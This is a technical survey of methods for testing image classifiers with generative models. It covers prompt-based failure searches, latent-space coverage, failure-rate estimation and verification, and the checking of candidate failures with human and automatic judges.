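A text-to-image model lets the tester request a kind of image directly. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did this without fine-tuning. They prompted Google's Imagen with "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and passed the images to a standard ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. A captioning model described each misclassified image. They fed these descriptions back into Imagen, measured which ones raised the failure rate, and shortened the ones that raised it most, sentence by sentence. They ignored confusions between closely related classes.

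| Prompt | Misclassified | Misclassified as the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly, on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chainlink fence) |
| Crayfish, in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% (snow leopard) |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% |

The descriptions also applied to other images. Among 30 photographs from a web search, the classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the plain flies. The number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four. The numbers are small, but they come from real photographs, and two other image generators gave similar results.

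The failure rates measured on generated images are much less reliable. The same classifier failed on 8% of the flies, 18% of the crayfish and 16% of the Persian cats in ImageNet's test images, between 17 and 145 times as often as on the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues suggest that this is because Imagen generates more typical examples. Imagen also generated the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, a higher rate than any of the three baseline failure rates on generated images. In some of the baseline "failures", the classifier may therefore have correctly labelled an image of the wrong animal.

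Their search also missed a worse problem than the one it found for cats. When they asked for a Persian cat walking in snow, the classifier failed on 8.15% of the images, but Imagen seldom adds snow unprompted, so the automatic search never tried it. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) lists attributes in advance and combines them in prompts. Five attributes with six values each give 7,776 combinations, but a combinatorial plan can cover every pair of values with only a few dozen prompts. The paper's tool, PromptAttack, accurately identified systematic errors in a controlled setting and then found new ones in ImageNet classifiers. It can still miss failures that require three particular values together or involve an unlisted attribute.

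*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from written requirements, such as "if the digit is a 7 and is very thick, then label it as 7". It selects the training images that meet the condition and uses them to fine-tune FLUX, a large text-to-image model, with LoRA. The images this model generates should also meet the condition, so the requirement gives the expected answer for each test. Across MNIST, celebrity portraits and simulated driving scenes, the tests found failures for 17 of 19 requirements. On MNIST, a classifier with 99.49% test accuracy did worst on very thick sevens.

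The reported false-positive rates are below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests, not of failures. In one driving requirement, the road ahead had to be clear for ten metres. All thirty failing images inspected had a car within that distance, so all thirty were false positives. The reported rate was still only 11.3% because most tests had passed. After images with cars 16 to 25 metres ahead were removed from the fine-tuning data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false positive.

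Newer tools use other models to write the prompts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes prompts, generates the images and reads the classifier's scores, for instance for the same picture in different seasons. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate tests and has people judge label preservation and realism separately. They can also answer "unsure", so ambiguous images are counted separately from confirmed failures.

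### What training on web images changes

A model trained on web images samples from the pictures on the web, filtered by a prompt, rather than from the inputs of a particular classifier. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9% of Imagen's pictures, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. If a classifier misread half of all blue crayfish, this real failure would add 4.5 percentage points to its failure rate on generated images but 0.005 points in the wild, so the generated images would overstate its effect by a factor of 900.

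The mismatch is greater when the classifier's inputs look unlike web photographs. Mozumder and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using the kernel inception distance, a measure similar to FID that works better with small samples. For very thick sevens, FLUX's distance was 0.308 with a prompt alone and 0.039 after fine-tuning. For portraits, which are common on the web, fine-tuning on automatically labelled images improved the average by only 1.3%.

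A newer generator does not necessarily match the classifier's data more closely. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports training ImageNet classifiers on images from text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were only class names, models that scored higher on text-to-image benchmarks tended to produce classifiers that did worse on real photographs.

Generators also leave traces in their images. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to identify which model had made an image was 98.94% accurate on an unfamiliar set of prompts. Passing every image through a VAE hardly reduced its accuracy. A classifier under test could react to the same traces, so a failure that appears with only one generator may be due to them rather than to the flies or flowers in the image. Wiles and colleagues guard against this by checking failures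 with other generators and real photographs.

A generator trained on web data can produce images of things that the classifier's developers never collected. If ImageNet has few cats in snow, a generator trained only on ImageNet will probably have the same gap. The web-trained generator is therefore useful for suggesting what might fail. To estimate how often the classifier fails in use, the tester needs real images, or at least the real frequency of each condition.

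### Which generator to use

- For small, simple images such as digits, start with a VAE if labelled seeds are available. It trains in minutes, and its encoder keeps the search near images that people have checked. If the reconstructions lose rare styles even at a low β, try a conditional GAN, but count those styles in its output first.

- For photographs, use a diffusion model fine-tuned on the classifier's own training images. If two seconds per image is too slow, a good conditional GAN with many more seeds is a reasonable alternative, as long as its recall is acceptable for each class.

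- For a suspected weakness that can be put into words, such as flies on flowers, use a text-to-image model. Fine-tune it if the classifier's inputs are digits, scans or anything else that is scarce on the web. Then look for the same failure in real photographs.

- For rare failures, begin with little truncation and moderate guidance, and accept that people will have to reject more images. Increase either setting only if checking takes too long, and count the rare styles again afterwards.

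- If two generators seem equally suitable, run 100 seeds through each and have people check the results. Compare confirmed failures per hour, including checking time, and keep both generators if they find different kinds of failure.

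## Measuring coverage and failure rates, and proving bounds

The number of failures a search finds depends on how the search works and how long it runs, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier fails. For example, a search that runs until it has 1,000 misclassifications will find 1,000 whether the classifier is good or poor. In Byun and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the classifier misclassified 30% of the images from their search but 0.33% of those the same generator made from random codes.

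Coverage measures which parts of the latent space the tests have reached, and random sampling estimates how often the classifier fails on generated images. A proof can show that the classifier doesn't misclassify any image generated from a given region of the latent space.

### Counting combinations

To measure coverage, a tester divides each latent coordinate into bins that are equally probable under the prior. With five bins, the cuts are at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. Six coordinates give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and full coverage requires at least one test in each.

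Combinatorial coverage asks for less. It picks a number t and requires that, for every choice of t coordinates, every combination of their bins occurs in at least one test. For t = 3 there are

C(6, 3) × 5³ = 20 × 125 = 2,500 combinations

Each test covers one combination for each of the 20 triples of coordinates, so at least 2,500/20 = 125 tests are necessary. Here 125 are also enough. Number the bins from 0 to 4, take every choice of a, b and c from 0 to 4, and put the six coordinates in bins

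a, a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c, a + 3b + 4c, a + 4b + c, c (modulo 5)

Any three of these values determine a, b and c, so every combination of three values occurs exactly once. Software testers call such a plan a covering array. It suits failures that depend on up to three coordinates but can miss those that depend on four.

The outermost bin runs from 0.84 to infinity, so a test at 0.9 covers it even if no test has an extreme value.

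### Measuring the coverage of a test set

In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed manifold combination coverage, which divides a VAE's latent space into cells and requires a test in each one. Their MNIST VAE had eight latent coordinates, and dividing each into three bins gave 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. They encoded digits from EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images per digit, and used only the encoder's means. Images of a single digit covered between 14.1% of the cells (for the 1s) and 29.9% (for the 4s), while all ten digits together covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73.4% for each digit and for all ten together, so it did not reveal when nine of the ten digits were missing.

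The MNIST images used to train the VAE covered 88.8% of the cells. If their latent codes had followed the prior, that many images would have left almost no cell empty. Some of the empty cells probably lie between clusters of digits, and filling them with generated images would mean testing the classifier on blurry shapes that aren't clear digits.

Full coverage is also impractical for larger codes. With 63 coordinates and 20 bins there are about 9 × 10⁸¹ cells. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, therefore count combinations of t coordinates. Their measure, IDC, works as follows:

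1. Reject images outside the training distribution with a separate detector.
2. Encode the others and keep the means of the active coordinates. A coordinate whose average KL divergence from the prior is below about 0.01 counts as noise.
3. Reject codes outside the thinnest shell that holds a chosen share of the prior, such as 99.99%.
4. Assign each coordinate to a bin and collect the combinations that occur.
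5. Divide their number by the number of combinations that can occur within the shell.

Step 2 matters because a collapsed coordinate puts every image in the middle bins, so its outer bins can never be covered. One of the FashionMNIST models had 16 coordinates, but only four were active. Step 1 takes nearly all the time. For 10,000 MNIST images, its detector took 8,216 seconds and the other steps took about five.

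Dola and colleagues used t = 3 and 20 bins in most experiments. For an MNIST model with six active coordinates, this gives 160,000 combinations, and the 10,000 test images covered 59% of them. That sounds low, but a random code has only one chance in 20³ = 8,000 of hitting a given combination. So n codes drawn from the prior cover about

1 − e^(−n/8,000)

of the combinations, which is 71% for n = 10,000. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the size of the test set. It also depends on the VAE. The same images had higher coverage with models whose codes matched the prior more closely, so percentages from different models aren't comparable.

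They used dSprites, whose factors are known, to check that IDC responds to variety as well as size. In one comparison, images showing two of the six scales covered 60.6% of the combinations. Adding about 12,000 images with a third scale raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images with the original two scales raised it only to 63.2%. New variety raised coverage more in 585 of the 750 such comparisons made before coverage levelled off. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn.

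### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. Their design almost guarantees this, because they built each series of test sets by adding images to the previous set, so neither number could fall. The total number of images in each set would correlate just as well with the number misclassified.

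In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) independently tested IDC on eight combinations of network and dataset, including ImageNet. They grouped each network's misclassified training images into clusters, treated each cluster as a fault, and measured the share of faults detected by each of many random subsets of the training images. IDC was strongly related to this share, but the relationship was usually far from linear and differed between networks, so a coverage of 70% doesn't mean that the tests detect 70% of the faults.

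They then fitted a separate curve for each network to predict the share of faults that a test set would detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.18 with IDC and 0.09 with the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately altered copies of the classifier that the tests can distinguish from the original. The subsets varied in size, and a larger subset tends to have both higher coverage and more faults, so part of the relationship probably reflects size alone.

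A test set can have a good mutation score and still lack variety. Dola and colleagues tested this with MNIST digits. Those that leaned left scored 100% and those that leaned right scored 93%, although each group lacked half the range of slant. Their IDC coverage was 36% and 33%, compared with 59% for both groups together. Dola and colleagues made the altered copies with a different tool than the one used in *TEASMA*. IDC is therefore more useful for finding what a test set lacks than for predicting how many failures the set will find.

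### What depends on disentanglement

Dropping collapsed coordinates and limiting the code's length don't require the coordinates to have any meaning. Full coverage doesn't either, because its cells fill the whole latent space whichever way the axes point. But coverage of t coordinates at a time depends on the axes, as the earlier example of rotated slant and thickness coordinates showed.

Dola and colleagues argue correctly that the bins still capture a feature spread over several coordinates, because every value of it falls in some cell, but a test set can have complete coverage without reaching all of those cells. Suppose a digit's slant is (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2 and there are five bins. Each test could set one of the four coordinates to −2 and put the other three in any bins, using 0.9 for the top bin. These tests can cover every combination of bins for any three coordinates, yet the slant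 never exceeds (3 × 0.9 − 2)/2 = 0.35 standard deviations. If slant had its own coordinate, even t = 1 coverage would require a test with slant above 0.84.

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, the models that penalise dependence between coordinates, are reasonable choices here. The dSprites experiment also had favourable conditions, with five active coordinates for five known factors.

### Covering the rare codes

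*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to generate tests. Its tool, CIT4DNN, builds a covering array in which every row specifies a cell that crosses the chosen shell. The tool draws a code from each cell and decodes it with a VAE. If the code falls outside the shell, a constraint solver finds one inside both the cell and the shell. The array depends on the number of coordinates but not on the images, so a tester can reuse it for another dataset. Swapping its columns gives a new set of tests with almost no extra work.

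For MNIST, with nine active coordinates, 20 bins and t = 3, the tool covered all 672,000 combinations with 14,658 tests in 15 seconds. Random sampling needed about 100,000 images and 137 seconds. By the formula above, 14,658 random codes would already cover about 84% of the combinations, so the array mainly helps with the remaining 16%.

CIT4DNN can also target rare codes. Dola and colleagues used the region between the shells that hold 99.99% and 99.9999% of the prior, where about one random code in 10,000 falls. On MNIST, CIT4DNN covered every combination in that region in 74 seconds. An hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion codes, 158,000 of which fell in the region, and those covered 88% of the combinations.

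The random method was needlessly slow, though. The direction and length of a standard normal code are independent, so one can draw a random direction and then a length from the right range. This would produce 158,000 rare codes almost instantly, but they would still cover only about 88% of the combinations.

The generated images had no labels, so a disagreement between two classifiers counted as a fault. The table gives the share of tests on which the two classifiers disagreed and the highest share possible on real test images, given their accuracies.

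| | Highest possible on real test images | Central 99% of the prior | Rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer, but unrecognisable images could produce the same pattern. Even in the central region, the classifiers disagreed on far more images than they could on real ones, which suggests that many of the generated images were unclear. The researchers compared generated images with real ones, by FID and by eye, only in the central region, and they expect images from codes too far outside it to stop resembling the training data. On a fourth dataset, of simulated driving scenes, rare codes produced no more disagreements than central ones.

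Rare codes also contribute little to the overall failure rate. If 19.6% of the codes in a region with probability 0.0001 led to failures, those failures would add only 0.002 percentage points. Rare codes are still worth testing separately when a failure would be dangerous, as when a car misses a white lorry against a bright sky, but their failure rate should not be mixed into the overall rate.

### Estimating how often the classifier fails

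The failure rate on generated images can be estimated by drawing codes from the prior, choosing classes in the proportions expected in use, and counting the failures. If there are k failures in n images, the estimate is k/n, and its standard error is about √k/n when failures are rare.

The 663 confirmed failures among Byun and Rayadurgam's 300,256 random digits give a failure rate of 0.221%, with a 95% interval of about 0.204% to 0.238%. The estimate is probably slightly too low, because people checked only the images on which the classifier disagreed with the intended label. They would have missed a failure if the generator drew a 9 when asked for a 4 and the classifier labelled it a 4.

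A sample with no failures still gives an upper limit. If the true rate is θ, the chance of no failures in n independent images is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After testing 3,000 images drawn independently from the prior without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Thousands of unsuccessful search attempts don't give the same limit, because they aren't independent draws.

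Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. If one image in a million causes a failure, finding ten failures takes about ten million images. At the speeds Maryam and colleagues measured, generating that many would take seven hours with a VAE and 220 days with a diffusion model.

Importance sampling needs fewer images. It draws codes from another distribution q(z) that produces more failures, then gives each failure the weight p(z)/q(z):

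estimate = (1/n) Σ p(z_i)/q(z_i), summed over the failures

The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every failing code a nonzero probability density. Suppose the classifier fails whenever one coordinate exceeds 4, which has a probability of 0.0000317. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million images to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the tester shifts that coordinate's mean to 4, about half the images are failures and roughly 450 images are enough.

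Suppose the classifier also fails when the coordinate is below −4. The shifted distribution almost never produces such codes, so the estimate will be half the true rate, and its standard error won't reflect the missing half. Drawing half the codes from the original prior helps, because no weight can then exceed 2, but it will still take about 63,000 draws on average to get the first code below −4. A varied search for failures can suggest where to put q, but it can't show that it has found every failure region.

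Changing many coordinates at once is also inefficient. Widening the sampling distribution by 20% in all 100 coordinates of a code makes the weights so unequal that 134 samples are about as useful as one drawn directly from the prior for estimating an average over the whole prior.

### From generated images to real ones

All of these estimates describe the generator's images. Let P be the distribution of real inputs, Q that of the generated ones, and A the set of failures. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images, so

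|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The difference can be as large as the distance if the classifier fails on exactly the images where P and Q differ most.

For images, this bound is nearly always useless. A generator with 64 latent coordinates can only produce images on a surface of at most 64 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. If real images have even a little independent noise in each pixel, they almost never fall exactly on that surface, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%.

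Rounding the pixels to 256 grey levels doesn't help much. If a detector can tell real from generated images with accuracy a on an equal mix, the distance is at least 2a − 1. A detector that is right 95% of the time therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.9, even if the detector relies on a faint texture that the classifier ignores.

Real test images give a more useful check. Byun and Rayadurgam's classifier misclassified 0.85% of MNIST's validation images, almost four times its confirmed failure rate on generated digits, probably because the generator made too few difficult digits.

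A tester can correct part of the difference by estimating the failure rate for each kind of image and weighting these rates by how common each kind is among real images. Suppose thick digits are 10% of real images but only 2% of generated ones, and the classifier fails on 5% of thick digits and 0.2% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.30% on the generated images, but 0.68% after reweighting. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of image that the generator never makes.

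### Robustness measured in the latent space

A failure rate doesn't show how close the correctly classified images are to being misclassified. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, defined eight measures, some of which address this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Latent generation accuracy | Share of random generated images that get the intended label |
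| Latent reconstruction accuracy | Share of reconstructed real images that get the right label |
| Local latent noise accuracy | Share of random changes to one image's code that leave the label right |
| Local latent adversarial robustness | Size of the smallest change to one code that makes the label wrong |
| Latent adversarial severity (two versions) | Average of that size over generated or reconstructed images |
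| Latent adversarial accuracy (two versions) | Share of generated or reconstructed images for which that size exceeds a limit |

Ordinary noise would make the codes longer and push them off the prior's shell. To prevent this, Buzhinsky and colleagues shrink the code as they add the noise:

z′ = (z + εδ)/√(1 + ε²)

where δ is a standard normal vector. If z follows the prior, so does z′, whatever the value of ε. A small ε barely changes the code, and a very large one replaces it with a new random code.

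The adversarial measures use a gradient search around the shrunken code z/√(1 + ε²). The search lowers the score of the right class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. When it finds a misclassification, it starts again with a smaller limit on the size of the change. It may miss a closer misclassification, so the result can overstate the classifier's robustness.

They tested five classifiers on each of three tasks: MNIST digits, the gender label of celebrity photographs, and bedrooms against churches. Each class had its own generative model, which makes changing the latent code less likely to change the class. On the celebrity photographs, training with visible noise raised the average pixel change needed for a misclassification from 0.0041 to 0.0143, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.8%. However, classifiers that were more robust to changes in the latent space tended to be more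 accurate, and robustness to pixel changes didn't predict robustness to latent changes. Five classifiers per task is limited evidence, but the result agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that certified pixel robustness gave little protection against generated digits.

### Proving that a region contains no misclassification

A search that finds no misclassification near a code doesn't prove that there is none. Verification tools attempt a proof by calculating limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. To verify a classifier on generated images, one joins the generator g to the classifier f, treats them as a single network whose input is the code, and tries to prove that

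f(g(z, y)) = y for every code z in a region R

The simplest method computes an interval of possible values for each number in the network. Suppose one latent coordinate z lies between −1 and 1, the generator makes two pixels, x₁ = z and x₂ = −z, and the classifier is right whenever 1 + x₁ + x₂ is positive. The sum is always 1, so the classifier is always right. But the intervals allow both pixels to be −1 at once, so the method's lower limit for the sum is −1, which is too low to prove this. Splitting the range of z into four equal parts raises the limit to 0.5 in each part, which is enough for a proof. The same split in ten coordinates would give 4¹⁰, or about a million, boxes. Better tools keep track of how the pixels depend on the latent coordinates, but they also lose precision as the networks get larger.

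In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo and colleagues placed a generative model in front of the classifier so that existing falsification and verification tools could work on the combined network. They tried seven tools, two classifiers and 93 generative models. The counterexamples resembled the training data much more closely than those found by searching over pixels, though performance varied with the tool and the model.

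*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman et al., 2020) presents GenProve, which makes the problem smaller by checking only the straight line between two codes, such as those for two poses of a face. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero) turns this line into a chain of straight pieces. The chain can have many pieces, so GenProve encloses some of them in boxes. It can prove that the classifier is right along the whole line, or give bounds on the share of the line where it is right. For example, if the classifier's margin falls steadily from 2 at one end to −1 at the other, the classifier is right on two-thirds of the line.

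Such a proof covers every code in R, including untested ones. It doesn't show that g(z, y) looks like class y, so it may certify a classifier that labels a smudge as a 4. It also doesn't cover real images that the generator can't reproduce exactly. A counterexample is only a candidate failure, and if the tool reaches no answer, the classifier may still be right throughout the region.

The region is usually tiny as well. A box that extends 0.1 either side of zero in ten coordinates contains about one part in 10¹¹ of the prior probability, and a line contains none. A sample of 3,000 images without a failure gives more information about the overall failure rate than a proof for one such box. The proof is more useful when the region has a clear meaning, such as every slant between two limits.

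Wong and Kolter, in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), learn such regions from data. They train a conditional VAE on pairs of images, such as the same room under different lighting. Given an image x, the decoder turns each code into a changed version of it, and the perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

A good set should contain a close match for each real change and give real changes a reasonably high probability. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE can meet both conditions, and use the sets to train classifiers to withstand lighting changes and common image corruptions.

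The certificates come from randomised smoothing, which avoids propagating bounds through the network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the code many times and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least p > ½ under the noise, it cannot change while the code moves by less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is 1.16. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and holds only with a chosen confidence because p is estimated from random samples.

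More recent work has extended verification through a generator to control systems. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (2025), Cai, Fan and Bak replaced the camera with a conditional GAN, joined it to the controller and the equations of motion, and verified several time steps as one large network. For an aircraft taxiing system, an earlier method's estimate of the states the aircraft could reach was 175% larger than theirs. For an emergency braking system, whose images had 24 times as many values, their method proved some states safe, while the earlier method could not prove any safe. These proofs also assume that the GAN can produce everything that matters in the real camera's images.

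## Checking that a reported failure is real

The cheapest check on a set of candidate failures needs no human judges, because it measures how many errors the generator causes by itself.

### The reconstruction control

One check is to encode and decode real test images that the classifier labels correctly, leaving the code unchanged, and count how many predictions change. These changes come from the decoder's blur, lost detail or artefacts. A search from the same kind of seeds would report about this many failures even if it never moved a code.

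In an invented example, a classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 test digits correctly, and 198 of those (2%) get a different label after reconstruction. The 980 correctly classified 4s account for 98 of these changes, because blur closes the gap at the top of the 4, and the other 8,920 digits account for 100. The floor is therefore 10% for 4s and 1.1% for the rest. If a tester searches from 500 4s and reports 60 failures, about 50 would have appeared without any search. A tester using the overall rate of 2% would have expected only ten, and the search would have looked much more effective than it was.

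Running the control on the 500 seeds themselves is more exact. Dropping the seeds that fail isn't always enough, because reconstruction may have reduced the margin of the others. If it lowers the classifier's probability of a 4 from 0.99 to 0.55, a very small step will then cause a misclassification. It helps to record that probability before and after reconstruction, and to try random steps of the same length as the search's steps, which shows how many errors come from distance alone.

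A changed prediction in the control can still be a real failure. If people can still read the blurred 4, it is a legitimate input and the classifier has failed on it. But the cause is blur, so a tester who reports a weakness on slanted 4s will lead the developers to work on the wrong problem. People should therefore check some of the reconstructions too. *VLTest* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, had people label 30 reconstructed seeds per task.

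For a search from random codes, the equivalent control is the classifier's error rate on the generated images before the search begins.

### Five test generators and 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella showed 220 people images from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, and DeepJanus changes vector drawings. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations are latent searches, and the latter changes the values that a generative model's first layers produce. Each tool made 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 misclassified images of pizzas for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus made no pizza images because it has no vector model for them.

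Two people and two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, judged each image. DAIV is the reconstruction-probability check by Dola and colleagues. SelfOracle also uses a VAE, but sets its threshold from the training images alone. The table gives counts out of 100 for the digits and out of 20 for the pizzas. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Tool | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Both people agree | Legitimate | Label kept |
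|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 93 | 75 | 69 |
| | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
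| | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 76 | 46 | 4 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| | SINVAD | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. Neither validator checks whether an image has kept its label, and the latent searches did worst at preserving labels. Both validators accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers. People agreed that 67 were legitimate, but only six still showed a 5. Most of the others were legitimate images of a different digit.

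The two latent searches used the same generator, BigGAN, to make the pizza images. All 20 of Feature Perturbations' images were confirmed failures, compared with five of SINVAD's 20. Riccio and Tonella suggest that this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training and SINVAD doesn't. The comparison covers one class and 20 images per tool, so it is weak evidence about other photographs, but it suggests that limits on the search can matter as much as the generator.

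The 78% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. People found most of the images legitimate, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Scott's π corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if both sides gave random verdicts at their average rates. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For DAIV on MNIST, P_o is 0.67 and P_e is 0.73, so π is −0.20. For SelfOracle, π is −0.09.

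The validators did even worse on images from latent searches. Neither rejected any of the 26 images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations that people agreed were not legitimate. This fits the earlier argument that a VAE-based threshold will accept nearly anything made by a generator trained on the same data.

People and the validators disagree because people judge what an image shows, while the validators measure how closely it resembles the training data. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits for faint background noise, though people read them easily. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, and the validators rejected all but one, though people recognised 46. On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned so many textures and edges that they could reconstruct almost anything, including SINVAD's patchworks of unrelated parts.

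### What to ask the judges, and how many to ask

For the digits, Riccio and Tonella let judges choose from all ten classes and "not a handwritten digit". This is the right form of question because a judge can report that the image has changed class or shows no digit. For the photographs, the choices were the expected class, the classifier's prediction, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". This shorter list is practical with a thousand classes, but it tells the judge which two answers to expect.

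Judges should not see the intended label. Merabishvili and colleagues hid the method, the truncation level and the classifier's output from their two judges, but asked them whether each image was a valid example of a named class. Judges might accept a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a valid 4 if asked about 4, and as a valid 9 if asked about 9. A tester limited to yes-or-no questions can measure this problem by asking half the judges whether each image is a valid example of the seed's class, and the other half whether it is a valid example of the class the classifier predicted. If 70% say yes to the first question and 60% to the second, many of the images must be acceptable as both.

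Suppose each judge reads a clear image correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two judges will both be right on 81% of images, and a majority of three will be right on 97%. Asking a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same majority but takes an average of about 2.2 judgements per image instead of three. *VLTest* used this arrangement and rejected any input on which no two judges agreed.

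Once each image has two or three judges, it is usually better to check more images than to add judges. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* collected 440 judgements on 44 photographs, about ten for each. Judges said the image still matched its label in 78.7% of judgements for the paper's own tool, 46.3% for a diffusion search based on Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, and 28.7% for Mimicry. The first two tools both had a misclassification rate of 100%, so the human check revealed a large difference that this rate did not show. But the diffusion search contributed only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. With two judges per image and an occasional third, 440 judgements could have covered 200 images.

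Riccio and Tonella accepted only surveys that passed an attention check, which is a question with an obvious answer. With eleven options, a person who clicks at random has a 9% chance of passing one check and a less than 1% chance of passing two. Including some real test images in the same batch also helps, because it shows how often careful judges reject ordinary digits.

Images on which the judges disagree should stay in the total. If two people can't agree on what an image shows, it doesn't meet the definition of a legitimate input. Riccio and Tonella discarded these images, which removed 134 of the 500 house numbers and half of SINVAD's pizzas. Of the remaining pizzas, 60% were legitimate, but they made up only 30% of all the pizzas SINVAD generated. Merabishvili and colleagues had their judges discuss each disagreement until they reached a consensus. This gives every image a verdict,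 but the tester no longer knows which images were hard to read.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for labeling written answers, which would suit images equally well. Two annotators labeled the answers in different random orders without knowing which system had produced each one. A third settled disagreements without seeing either label, and the researchers froze the files before looking up which system had produced each answer.

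The judges also have to see the candidate failures, not a random sample of everything the generator made. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters existing images with language and diffusion models, had people check 300 randomly chosen images, and only one no longer matched its label. The rate among misclassified images could be much higher. Suppose a generator turns one image in 300 into another class, and the classifier fails on 1% of the rest. Out of 30,000 images, 100 have changed class and 299 are true failures. The classifier will probably give most of the changed images their new class, which doesn't match the original label, so nearly all of them become candidates and about a quarter of the candidates are false.

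### Automatic judges in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are the obvious replacement for human judges, but their measured agreement with people depends heavily on the question.

In *GenOlympiad* (2026), such a model judged whether generated images met the requirements of a prompt, and it agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the image, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it first had to ground its answer in that evidence. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) reports much lower agreement, 66.5% on 415 image outputs, with a Scott's π of 0.28. By the formula above, chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement.

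Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. The three judges compared in *GenOlympiad* agreed with one another on more than 96% of questions, so they probably share many of their mistakes. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that multimodal language models matched people on overall ratings of generated images but were far worse at detecting incorrect anatomy. The judges probably share this weakness, which matters a great deal here because a search for failures can produce images such as a dog with five legs.

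*VLTest* gives the most useful figures for a tester, because its filter checks whether an altered image still has the expected answer. Before filtering, 86.5% of the image variants were correct in this sense. The filter kept 82.7% of all variants, and 95.4% of those were correct. It also rejected 8.8% of the correct variants, which made up 44% of its rejections. A tester looking for rare failures should therefore also have people label a sample of the rejected images.

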